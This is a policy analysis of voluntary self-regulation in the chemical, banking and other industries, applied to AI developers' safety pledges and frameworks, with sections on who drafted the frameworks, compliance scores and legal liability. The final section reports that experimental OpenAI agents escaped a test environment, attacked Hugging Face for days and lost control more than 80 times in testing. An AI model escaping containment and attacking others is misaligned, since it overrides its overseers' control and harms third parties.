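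Accidents may be a better measure than pollution for judging a programme that an industry set up after an accident. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied accidents at 2,963 plants over the same years and found results favourable to Responsible Care. This is compatible with the pollution finding, because an explosion costs a company a great deal even if nobody inspects the plant, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A firm might therefore follow the safety codes to save money but ignore the pollution code.

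### After Responsible Care brought in outsiders

The research on Responsible Care had some influence on the programme. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox directly helped improve it. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that by October 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain third-party certification.

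In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from members' and non-members' plants before and after certification began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, they found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions, which suggests that the lack of checking was not the only problem.

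The result for accidents was similar. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants over the same period and found no statistically significant average effect. Neither result proves that certification had no effect, and accidents are rare enough that a real effect could be hard to detect. But a certifier can confirm that a plant has a system for managing pollution without showing that the plant pollutes less.

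### ISO 14001

The most encouraging evidence comes from ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To be certified, a plant must review its environmental practices, plan how to improve them, assign responsibility for them and pass an outside audit. Certification initially costs between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per plant. The plant is audited again every year, but the organisation seems to have no other way to punish a plant that ignores the standard.

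Potoski and Prakash compared 151 certified American plants with 3,558 others. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a plant as violating clean-air rules, which averaged 11.4%, or 2.7 months out of 24. After adjusting for selection and for each plant's earlier record, they estimated that certification reduced this share by 7.7 percentage points, or 1.8 months. The estimated effect is large but imprecise, as the reported standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 14 points.

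Potoski and Prakash's adjustment also assumes that the amount a plant emits affects its legal record only by changing how likely it is to seek certification. They argue, reasonably, that American clean-air rules mostly govern equipment and procedures rather than amounts emitted. The assumption is still disputable, because a plant with neglected equipment might well emit more and break the rules more often. Their results did not depend on this assumption alone.

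*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified plants also reduced their emissions more than others did. Other researchers have had less success finding such effects, and one team saw no improvement in the regulatory performance of British sites.

### Signing without inspection

The United Nations Global Compact resembles the Dumfries House Principles in form, with ten broad principles and a prestigious sponsor. The UN launched it in July 2000 to cover human rights, labour and the environment, and later added anti-corruption. To join, a company sends a letter of support from its chief executive. It must then publish an annual progress report, which nobody verifies. The UN removes companies only for failing to report, and for most of the 2000s a new member could go four years without reporting before being removed.

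This leniency was deliberate. John Ruggie, who did much to design the Compact, called its core "a learning forum" in which good practices would spread through dialogue and competition. The Compact is therefore a good test of the optimistic theory that firms will improve through learning and shared values.

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed nearly 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010 and used several methods to correct for selection. Members did worse than non-members on the aspects of human rights and environmental performance that are costly to change. They did better on superficial ones. Berliner and Prakash call this strategic shirking, meaning that members take cheap, positive steps and avoid expensive ones. (The "blue" in the title is the colour of the UN flag.)

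An early version of research by Sastry and colleagues, using lending data from 19 European countries, found that banks that pledged to bring their financing to net-zero emissions cut lending to the polluting industries they had targeted. But banks without a commitment changed their lending by about as much, so a signatory's record can be misleading unless it is compared with that of non-signatories. The banks that made commitments did benefit from them through higher ratings for environmental and social responsibility.

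In a later version, *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) examined whether banks were instead helping their customers become cleaner. These customers were no more likely to set targets for cutting emissions or to reduce their verified emissions, and the banks had not increased their financing of renewable energy. Unlike many studies that find no effect, this one had enough data to rule out even a moderate one.

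Governments have also run voluntary programmes. Under the 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked firms in the early 1990s to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, first by 33% and then by 50%. In the best-known evaluation, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that participants reduced these releases more than non-participants did. But Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list two studies that find programmes of this kind effective and three that find them ineffective at best. Khanna co-wrote studies in both groups.

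### Who wrote the programme and who checked it

| Programme | Who wrote it? | Outside check of compliance? | Could it expel members? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | The industry's trade association | No | Yes, but it had never done so | Pollution no better and possibly worse; favourable results on accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | The same association | Yes | Not established | No discernible average effect of certification on pollution or accidents |
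| ISO 14001 | A standards body, with heavy input from multinationals | Yes, for certified plants | No clear sanctions, but annual audits | 7.7 percentage points less time in violation of clean-air rules |
| UN Global Compact | The UN | No | Only for failing to report | Worse on costly measures, better on superficial ones |
| Banks' net-zero commitments | Largely the banks | Not established | Not established | No change in lending; even moderate effects excluded |
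| EPA's 33/50 programme | The US government | No audit of pledges, but a public emissions register | No | Studies disagree |

The programmes without an outside check mostly failed to improve the conduct they targeted, while ISO 14001, which had one, probably succeeded. Berliner and Prakash conclude that monitoring makes the difference, citing a 2013 version of the certification study in which members of Responsible Care began to pollute less than non-members once outsiders monitored them. The published 2019 version doesn't support this, at least on average. Outside checking may be necessary for a programme to work, but the evidence from Responsible Care suggests that it isn't enough.

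One or two programmes of each type are too few to show that a programme needs both an outside author and an outside check. ISO 14001 comes closest to having both. The UN wrote the Global Compact without checking compliance, the chemical industry wrote Responsible Care and later had outsiders check it, and neither combination seems to have worked. However, multinational companies had a large part in drafting ISO 14001, so by the standard applied to AI frameworks it may be closer to co-drafted than external.

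The programmes also differ in too many other ways to separate the two explanations. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management* points out that environmental standards from trade associations and from standards organisations differ in their objectives, monitoring and sanctions. Plants chose to pay for an ISO audit, whereas Responsible Care imposed certification on firms that had already joined. Even comparing Responsible Care before and after it required certification is imperfect, because the association had rewritten the codes by 2002, only three years before the requirement. Separating the explanations would take a programme that added outside checks without changing its text.

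### What carries over to AI developers

Taken at face value, the table suggests that an assessor should expect an unchecked AI pledge to have almost no effect on compliance until evidence shows otherwise. That expectation deserves more weight the more AI developers resemble chemical companies and banks.

An important difference is that AI has no register of safety tests, security measures or decisions to delay a release comparable to those for other industries. American plants estimate their own toxic emissions, but the law requires members and non-members above a certain size to report them using the same list of chemicals. European credit registries record loans whether or not the lender has made a climate pledge. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and they warned that in many others a study like theirs "would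 be almost impossible".

The theory predicts that firms shirk more when outsiders can see less, so the shortage of data also affects how firms behave. If AI developers acted like members of the Global Compact, they would publish more safety documents and so score better in assessments based on public evidence, while their testing and security stayed the same or got worse.

Poor data can also make a programme's members look worse than they are. King and Lenox considered whether members of Responsible Care looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. Similarly, a developer that tests its models thoroughly and publishes alarming results may look more dangerous than one that never ran the tests.

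The kinds of firms that sign may also differ between AI and other industries. The dirtier firms joined in chemicals, as did the largest banks and those most exposed to polluting industries. Prakash and Potoski argue in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that ISO 14001 appeals most to firms in the middle. In AI, the available evidence suggests that firms already close to meeting a framework were more likely to sign it. A simple comparison of members with non-members made Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, look worse than it was, but a similar comparison of AI developers would probably make a pledge look better than it is. An assessor therefore can't use another industry to estimate the size, or even the direction, of the correction for selection.

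There are only around a dozen frontier developers, so there is little hope of repeating these studies on them. The largest study covered thousands of plants, and even with 151 certified plants, Potoski and Prakash could not distinguish a one-point effect from a 14-point effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries, nearly all firms tend to join a voluntary programme at about the same time, which leaves no firms to compare them with. This largely fits the White House commitments of July 2023, which seven leading developers joined on the same day. A developer also has nothing like separate plants in New Jersey and Louisiana to compare.

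A small industry may nevertheless find it easier to make a pledge work. AI developers could reasonably fear that a disaster at one company would discredit all of them, as Bhopal discredited chemical companies, and each firm in a small industry bears a larger share of any common loss. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm 3 and reduces the industry's expected losses by 20, which all firms share equally. With 130 firms, each firm's share of the benefit is about 0.15, so no firm would pay for the safeguard out of self-interest. With 12 firms the share is 1.7, which is still less than the cost, but with six it is 3.3, so paying is worthwhile. The firm that causes a disaster would probably suffer more than an equal share of the loss, which strengthens the case for paying.

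The history of Responsible Care suggests that fear of a shared bad name is not enough to change companies' conduct. Jennifer Nash, in a survey of American trade-association codes, notes that such codes have appeared only in industries that people consider untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. This fear is therefore a common reason for starting a programme, but it did not lead chemical companies to cut pollution faster. One explanation, from King and Lenox, is that an association can try to protect its members' reputation by changing what the public thinks instead of what the members do. The more favourable findings on accidents give some reason for hope, because preventing a catastrophic AI failure is more like preventing an explosion than reducing routine emissions. But chemical plants have accidents often enough for their managers to learn from them, and an AI developer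 may get no such practice before a catastrophe.

Nuclear power is probably a closer parallel than any programme in the table because, like frontier AI, the industry had few companies, and they had good reason to fear one another's mistakes. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In a 1994 book, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His book is a case study without a comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the statistical work on chemicals.

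The utilities also answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant and which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". AI developers mostly lack such a regulator. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded from the comparison that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm's conduct and have no stake in protecting it. Regulation had also reduced competition between the utilities, so a company that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing customers to one that didn't.

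## Frameworks the firms helped draft compared with frameworks written by others

AI developers helped write most of the frameworks they have endorsed. Governments have some reason to welcome this, because a firm may work harder at a plan it helped make, but also some reason to worry, because the firm can use the drafting to resist duties it does not want. To weigh these effects, an assessor first has to establish who wrote each text, which is often difficult because firms and governments tend to negotiate in private and publish only the result.

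### Who held the pen

Firms help write frameworks to different degrees, and one test of a firm's role is whether it could have kept a sentence out of the final text.

| Step | Who writes the text | Could the firm keep a sentence out? |
|---|---|---|
| Own policy | The firm alone | Yes, and it can delete the sentence later |
| Industry body | An association of firms | Only if enough other members agree |
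| Negotiated | The firm together with a government or another convener | Yes, by withholding its agreement |
| Consulted | Others, after hearing the firm's views | No, it can only argue |
| Written without the firm | Others | No |

The top three rows describe co-drafted frameworks and the bottom two describe external ones. The same framework can be co-drafted for one firm and external for another, so an assessor should place each firm on the scale separately. For example, a firm that negotiates a pledge in July is a co-drafter, while a firm that signs the finished pledge in September is endorsing an external text.

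| Framework | Most likely step | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' frontier safety frameworks | Own policy | Firms publish and revise them in their own names | High |
| Frontier Model Forum technical reports | Industry body | The Forum writes them in consultation with its members | High |
| White House commitments, for July 2023 signatories | Negotiated | Press accounts, and a text that names signatories' own models | Medium |
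| White House commitments, for later signatories | Written without the firm | They signed a text that mostly existed already | Medium |
| Seoul commitments | Negotiated | Two governments announced that companies had agreed to them | Low |
| Dumfries House Principles | Negotiated or consulted | Confidential talks, which news reports describe differently | Low |
| US model-evaluation framework (August 2026) | Consulted | Firms met officials to review a draft | Low |
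| EU Code of Practice | Consulted | Independent experts drafted it and took comments from firms | High |
| G7 code of conduct | Consulted or written without the firm | Governments issued it | Low |

Four of these nine placements are little better than guesses. One is the American framework for evaluating advanced models before release, which President Trump's administration prepared under an executive order of 2 June 2026. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies had gone to Washington to review the current draft. It is unclear from these reports whether officials were consulting the firms on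 a text they were still willing to change or showing them one that others had already settled.

The White House had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders can't derive indicators of compliance from a text they can't read, so they would have no way to check whether a firm that endorsed the framework was following it.

The scale is also hard to apply when a framework's authors work in the industry but do not speak for their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI company employees. Neither company's management wrote the letter, so it is an external text for both. But if some of its authors also run safety tests at those companies, then the staff who do the work already believe in it, an advantage usually claimed for co-drafting. To credit the endorsement with a later pause or delay, an assessor would still have to show that the company had not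 decided on that pause or delay before endorsing the letter.

### What each view predicts

Supporters of co-drafting expect firms to comply more fully with texts they helped write. A developer's engineers know which tests they can run before a launch and which would take a year, so a text that draws on their advice should contain fewer requirements the firm cannot meet. Staff who argued over a clause will also remember its purpose, and may defend it when a product team wants to skip it.

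Total compliance is a poor test of whether co-drafting motivates firms, because a firm can reach 100% by writing what it already does into the framework. If co-drafting does motivate firms, they should also comply better with duties that go beyond their existing practice.

Sceptics expect frameworks that firms helped draft to contain weaker commitments. A firm that can block wording will tend to block commitments that would be expensive to meet, and a government that wants firms to sign publicly may let it. If so, co-drafted frameworks should contain more duties that the firms already perform, weaker verbs and fewer deadlines than frameworks written by others.

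Authorship could also matter later, if a duty becomes more burdensome than the firm expected. A firm can quickly amend its own policy, but if it has signed someone else's text, it can only comply, break its commitment or withdraw. A firm that foresees the problem can refuse to sign. Firms' own policies are therefore likely to change often, sometimes in the firm's favour, while external texts are likely to keep their wording but attract fewer signatories.

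All three predictions could be true together. Firms might carry out co-drafted duties more reliably, have fewer of them, and later delete some.

### Two texts with ten duties each

A hypothetical example shows why the framework with better compliance may change a developer's conduct less. A developer signs two frameworks, each with ten duties. Without signing, it would have continued its existing practices but taken on none of the additional duties.

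| | Co-drafted text | External text |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that are existing practice, all met | 8 | 4 |
| Additional duties | 2 | 6 |
| Additional duties met | 2 | 3 |
| Compliance | 100% | 70% |
| Changes in conduct | 2 | 3 |

The effect on compliance is 100 − 80 = 20 percentage points for the co-drafted text and 70 − 40 = 30 points for the external one. A government that looked only at compliance rates would choose the co-drafted text, even though it changed conduct less.

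The external text does better here even though the firm breaks three of its six additional duties. It would tie with the co-drafted text if the firm met only two of the six, so it does better whenever the firm meets more than two.

That comparison assumes that the firm signs both texts. Suppose ten identical firms all sign the co-drafted text and make 20 changes in total. If all ten sign the external text, they make 30 changes, but if only six sign it, they make 18. More than two-thirds of the firms must sign the external text for it to lead to more changes than the co-drafted one, so a demanding text that most firms refuse to sign can change conduct less than a modest one that they all sign.

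Counting changes also treats them all as equally important. One outside test for dangerous biological knowledge could easily matter more than two new pages on a company's website. An assessor should therefore report the totals, list the additional duties in each text, and say which ones the firm met.

### The July and September signatories

The White House commitments of 2023 come closest to a real test, because two groups of firms signed nearly the same text at different stages. Seven signed in July and eight in September. When Wang and colleagues scored the public evidence of their compliance at the end of 2024, the July signatories averaged 69.0% and the September ones 44.6%. (The September figure includes four disputed passes for Palantir and Scale AI. Without them it is 42.9%.)

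Supporters of co-drafting would expect the 24-point gap if the July group negotiated the text and the September group merely accepted it. The evidence that the July group negotiated is suggestive but indirect. An Associated Press story, carried in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), describes safeguards "brokered by" the Biden administration, which implies that the companies had a say. The same story appeared in KSL's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others agree to AI safeguards* under a headline calling them safeguards "set by the White House", which implies the opposite. AGORA's policy database entry, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), classifies the document as enacted by a private-sector company, which shows who made the commitments but not who drafted the text.

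The July version of the text offers a better clue because it listed models at the industry frontier, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. All four companies were signatories. Whoever wrote the text seems to have had these companies in mind and probably talked with them, although an official could have compiled the list from public sources. No participant appears to have published an account of the drafting.

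The White House changed which models the commitments covered before the September firms signed, so those firms may have had some influence too. But the new wording imposed duties on firms behind the frontier that the July wording would not have. A firm bargaining in its own interest is unlikely to have asked for that, so the idea for the change more likely came from the White House.

Even if the July firms did negotiate, they differed from the September firms in another important way. Six of the seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the time of the scoring, and none of the September firms did:

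| | Forum members | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 74.4% (6 firms) | 36.7% (Inflection) |
| Signed in September 2023 | No firms | 44.6% (8 firms) |
| Signed in July 2024 | No firms | 13.3% (Apple) |

An assessor would need some Forum members that signed in September, or several non-members that signed in July, to separate the effect of authorship from other differences between members and non-members. The only such firm is Inflection, a non-member that signed in July, and it scored about eight points below the September average. If helping to write the commitments had made firms keep them, Inflection should have scored higher.

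However, Inflection is a poor test case because Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, nine months before the scoring period ended. By then, most of the people who agreed to the commitments were gone. Wang and colleagues also mention that Inflection was the only one of the seven July signatories that did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about their progress on the first anniversary.

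Forum members probably score well mainly because of the kind of firms they are, rather than because they joined. The Forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help members comply, and membership helped companies pass one of the 30 indicators, on sharing information about risks. But one indicator adds only 3.3 percentage points, and the gap between members and September signatories is about 30 points. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were already among the leading developers when they founded the Forum, the same month they signed the commitments. Leading developers have more money for safety work and more reason to write about it.

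Default passes on watermarking make the July group's lead look smaller than it is. Six of the eight September signatories passed the four watermarking indicators by default because they had no models that produced sound or pictures, compared with only two of the seven July signatories, Anthropic and Inflection. Without the default passes, averages calculated from the published scores are about 67% for the July group and 39% for the September group, and the gap grows to nearly 29 points. The larger gap is not evidence that authorship caused it, because it still compares leading developers with firms that mostly have other businesses.

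Extra time is a weak explanation, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the July firms' business practices fitted the commitments better. That could be because the firms steered the text towards what they were already doing when they helped draft it, or because the White House began with firms whose practices it wanted others to copy. In either case, the July firms would score higher without having changed more.

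The Seoul commitments allow a similar but much weaker comparison. Ten of the original 16 signatories published a safety framework for severe risks, compared with two of the four that joined later. The later firms had less time to write one, and one more framework among them would have put their rate above the original group's. It is also unclear how much the original signatories contributed to the Seoul text.

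### Whether negotiated texts ask for less

According to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023), the White House commitments didn't go "nearly as far" as provisions in several AI bills that Congress was considering in July 2023. This only weakly supports the sceptics. Members of Congress can propose a strict bill without anyone else's agreement, and many bills never become law. The White House would have needed the companies' consent to the commitments even if officials had drafted them alone.

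The commitments were also vague about enforcement. Michigan Public (2023) reported no exact outline for how the White House could hold companies accountable. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, promised to use "every lever" the federal government had, but added that legislation was necessary. Companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, and a government in a hurry might reasonably accept weak terms for a temporary measure.

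A fairer test compares what different texts ask for on the same subject. Outside evaluation is a good choice because it is expensive and exposes a firm to criticism:

| Text | Likely authorship | What it asks for on outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Negotiated with the July signatories | External red-teaming, with no named auditor |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Probably negotiated | Outside evaluation "as appropriate", and an account of how outsiders are involved, "if at all" |
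| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Experts, after consulting firms | Independent external evaluation, if firms can find qualified assessors, and free access for evaluators |

The Code, the external text, is the most demanding of the three, as the sceptics predict. It is also the latest, and it explains how to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A firm that objected to outside evaluation could refuse to sign the Code but would still have to obey the Act, so the drafters had more room to be strict than officials in Washington or Seoul had.

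The accord of September 2026 is a partial counterexample, because its six signatories accepted an outside auditor or evaluator. A government can evidently get firms to accept outside checks in a voluntary agreement, at least after a year of serious incidents. Voluntary frameworks may have become stricter mostly because AI became more dangerous, regardless of who wrote them.

### Rewriting a policy of one's own

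Anthropic has repeatedly revised its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic was one of four developers that had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause development unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds.

Many revisions are harmless or even necessary. A firm that wrote its first policy in 2023 had to guess how models would become dangerous and which tests would detect it. Some of those guesses were bound to be wrong, and keeping a useless test for consistency would protect nobody. A pledge to pause alone is also weak because rivals may continue. The strongest criticism is about timing. A pledge to pause doesn't restrict a firm until a model approaches the threshold, so a firm that withdraws it at that point was never restricted by it.

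A firm can also raise its compliance score by deleting a promise it is about to break. If a developer meets nine of the ten duties in its policy and deletes the tenth, a promise to pause, its compliance rises from 90% to 100% even though its conduct has not improved.

Anthropic also endorsed the Seoul commitments, a negotiated text whose promise to stop in extreme cases it cannot remove by editing its own policy. If a revised policy would allow the company to continue in a situation where it promised under the Seoul commitments to stop, an assessor can report the conflict.

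The protection is limited because the Seoul text lets each signatory set its own thresholds. Even if governments settled the wording of the promise to stop, a firm could leave that promise in place and raise the level of danger at which it applies. When a framework lets a firm set a definition in this way, an assessor should treat the definition as the firm's own policy and watch it for changes.

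Wang and colleagues note that although the Biden administration's executive order on AI was later rescinded, nobody rescinded the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House. A pledge can be forgotten even if nobody withdraws it, but critics can still hold a firm to wording that the firm cannot change.

### Refusing the EU Code

Meta and xAI could not rewrite the EU Code, and neither signed all of it. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the copyright rules as an overreach.

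Meta had earlier signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which were less strict and which it probably had some chance to influence. Its record fits the prediction that firms accept texts they helped negotiate and refuse stricter ones written by others. But the Code, unlike those pledges, is also connected to a binding law. A company may worry that regulators will treat its signature as an admission of what the law requires. Meta objected partly because of legal uncertainty, so it might have refused the same text even if it had helped draft it.

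xAI's choice doesn't fit the simplest version of the sceptics' view, in which a firm accepts the cheap duties and rejects the costly ones. The safety and security chapter contains some of the most demanding duties for a frontier developer, including external evaluation. xAI might have judged that its existing safety framework already covered much of the chapter, or that disclosure and copyright threatened its business more. An assessor could investigate the first possibility by comparing the chapter with what xAI had published before it signed.

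The refusals also matter less than they would have under a purely voluntary text, because Meta and xAI still have to comply with the Act. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they meet their duties under the Act, a benefit that other pledges lack. Fewer firms might have signed without it. The 27 signatories are therefore weak evidence that a demanding text written by others can attract most of an industry without the backing of a law.

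When a firm publicly refuses to sign a framework, customers and regulators know the date and the text it refused, so they can ask which duties it rejects. A firm that signs every framework and later quietly revises its own policy may never have to answer that question.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Reports disagree about who wrote the Dumfries House Principles and what the companies did with them. According to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), the Ditchley Foundation developed the text in confidential talks with participants after the King's meeting with AI leaders in September 2026. Ditchley, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, said that the people who worked on the text came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities.

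| Source | Who wrote the principles | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Constantin | Ditchley, in talks with participants | Their staff worked on the text |
| IT-Online | They "evolved" through talks that Ditchley facilitated | OpenAI made a supportive remark |
| LaCasse | Ditchley | Signed on |
| The National | The companies "forged" them | Backed them and attended the launch |

Other coverage doesn't settle whether the companies helped draft the principles. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* describes the companies as having agreed the principles. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes guidelines developed with them. An Associated Press story on WSOC-TV mentions only that their representatives were at the launch when Ditchley published the text.

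These descriptions are compatible if Ditchley wrote the drafts and the companies' staff commented on them. They don't establish whether a company could have blocked a sentence, which would make the process a negotiation rather than a consultation. LaCasse reports that the King thanked participants for their engagement despite "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". The disagreement suggests that people took the wording seriously, but nobody has said what they disagreed about or who prevailed.

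Without a list of signatories, the evidence only supports calling the companies participants and supporters. An announcement can count as an endorsement without a signature, but it should come from somebody who can commit the company. The National describes Google DeepMind chairman Demis Hassabis as the most notable technology figure behind the plan, and reports that he stopped running Google's AI work in August. Anthropic sent its regional policy lead to the launch. Neither man's presence shows that the people who decide when to release a model have accepted a new constraint.

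The ten principles fit the prediction that co-drafted texts require little of firms. One principle is that AI is an essential engine of human progress, and another is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. Both are opinions, so no company could breach them. A third, that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", does concern conduct but includes no test, deadline or named actor. Mynet's *İngiltere Kralı 3. Charles bu sözlerle duyurdu!*, a Turkish news report, describes all ten as voluntary and non-binding.

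The companies don't deserve all the blame for this vagueness. The Ditchley text was meant to express values, and charities, universities and officials had to accept the wording too. A group without any companies might have written something equally general. Some of the text is also less comfortable for developers than one would expect from an industry document. According to WSOC-TV, it acknowledges "potential existential risks" and requires humans to stay in control because the "stakes are ultimate".

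The King told guests that the principles were not the final word and that he hoped they would help people "translate principle into practice", LBC reports. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said in remarks published by IT-Online that this would mean deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, monitoring systems as they change and being able to intervene when something goes wrong. An assessor could turn each of these into an indicator. If a company adopted these practices in 2027 and cited the principles as its reason, that would be much better evidence that the principles had an effect than the company's attendance at Buckingham Palace.

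### Separating authorship from the kind of firm

The available evidence doesn't show that helping to write a framework makes a firm more likely to take on a new duty. The main support for that idea is the July signatories' high scores, but the firms' size and existing practices explain those scores at least as well. There is somewhat better evidence that texts require less when firms negotiate them, although the strictest comparison text is backed by law. Firms' freedom to rewrite the text is the best-supported consequence of authorship, since four leading developers have used it to weaken or drop a demanding promise.

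Older voluntary programmes in other industries offer little evidence on whether it matters who writes a framework, because Responsible Care and ISO 14001 differed in their outside checks as well as their authorship.

Researchers could learn more from the Code's drafts. The European Commission published three before the final version in July 2025. A researcher could list the duties in each draft, mark which ones each developer was already performing, and see which disappeared after the developers commented. If duties that required something new disappeared much more often than duties that described existing practice, that would be fairly direct evidence that firms weaken the texts they influence. Civil society groups, governments and other companies also commented, so the researcher would have to match each deletion to the submissions that asked for it.

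Researchers could also use drafts to test the more hopeful view that firms better fulfill duties they helped shape. Firms sometimes propose a different way to achieve an aim instead of opposing it. Where the drafters accepted such a proposal, researchers could check whether the firm that made it later carried out the duty more fully than similar firms that had only received the finished text. Governments could make such studies possible for future pledges by publishing the drafts and the companies' comments after negotiations end.

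## Legal, political and competitive reasons to keep or drop a pledge

No court can fine a developer just for breaking the Seoul commitments, but the developer may face a lawsuit for misleading people. California and the European Union have since written some of the same commitments into law. Politics and competition also affect whether a firm keeps a pledge, since the government that asked for it can lose office and rivals can ignore their own pledges.

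### What a deception case requires

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived.

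Suppose Firm A states on its website that it tests every model for biological risks before release, then sells a model it never tested. The FTC would have a fairly strong deception case, because the statement is specific and false, and the agency presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material.

The FTC would find it much harder to bring a case against Firm A for saying that it is "committed to responsible AI". Courts treat boasts like this as puffery, which no reasonable buyer takes as a statement of fact, and the FTC couldn't name anything that Firm A had failed to do. A promise to "work toward" outside testing is not much easier to enforce, because Firm A can point to a single meeting about it. The clauses that two careful scorers read differently are also the easiest for a company to defend in court.

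A company that breaks a promise hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, because it may have meant to keep the promise and later changed its mind. The FTC has a better case if the company stopped acting on the promise but left it on its website, where customers continued to read it. Promises to ministers at a summit are even harder to bring a case over, unless the company repeats them to customers.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually orders the company to stop, and the order often lasts 20 years and may require outside assessments. If the company violates the order, the FTC can seek large penalties. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of that settlement. For an AI developer, the main consequence of a first case could therefore be that a voluntary promise becomes a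 binding order.

### What the FTC is investigating

The FTC's public statements do not show that its current investigation of AI firms concerns safety pledges. On 30 September 2026, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others but gave no details (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). According to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior official said the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harms to consumers.

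Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed both companies. The subpoenas cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and some marketing materials, according to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials could well include safety promises. But the FTC could also win a case against a company that had never promised anything, by showing that its practices were unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits.

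The investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, so a breach of the September accord can't have prompted it. The FTC also hasn't said whether it has found any violation. An assessor shouldn't yet count the investigation as a penalty for breaking a pledge.

### State lawsuits over safety promises

States have gone further than the FTC. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by saying it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with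 its own internal policies".

This case is probably the closest a government has come to suing a developer for breaking its own safety promises, although internal policies differ from a published framework. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which means endangering a community or a considerable number of people. The nuisance claim doesn't require the state to show that a customer was misled. That helps the state because most people put at risk by a dangerous test aren't customers of the company running it.

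The size of any fines would depend on how a court counted violations. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it instead counted a million misled users, they would total $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

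An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

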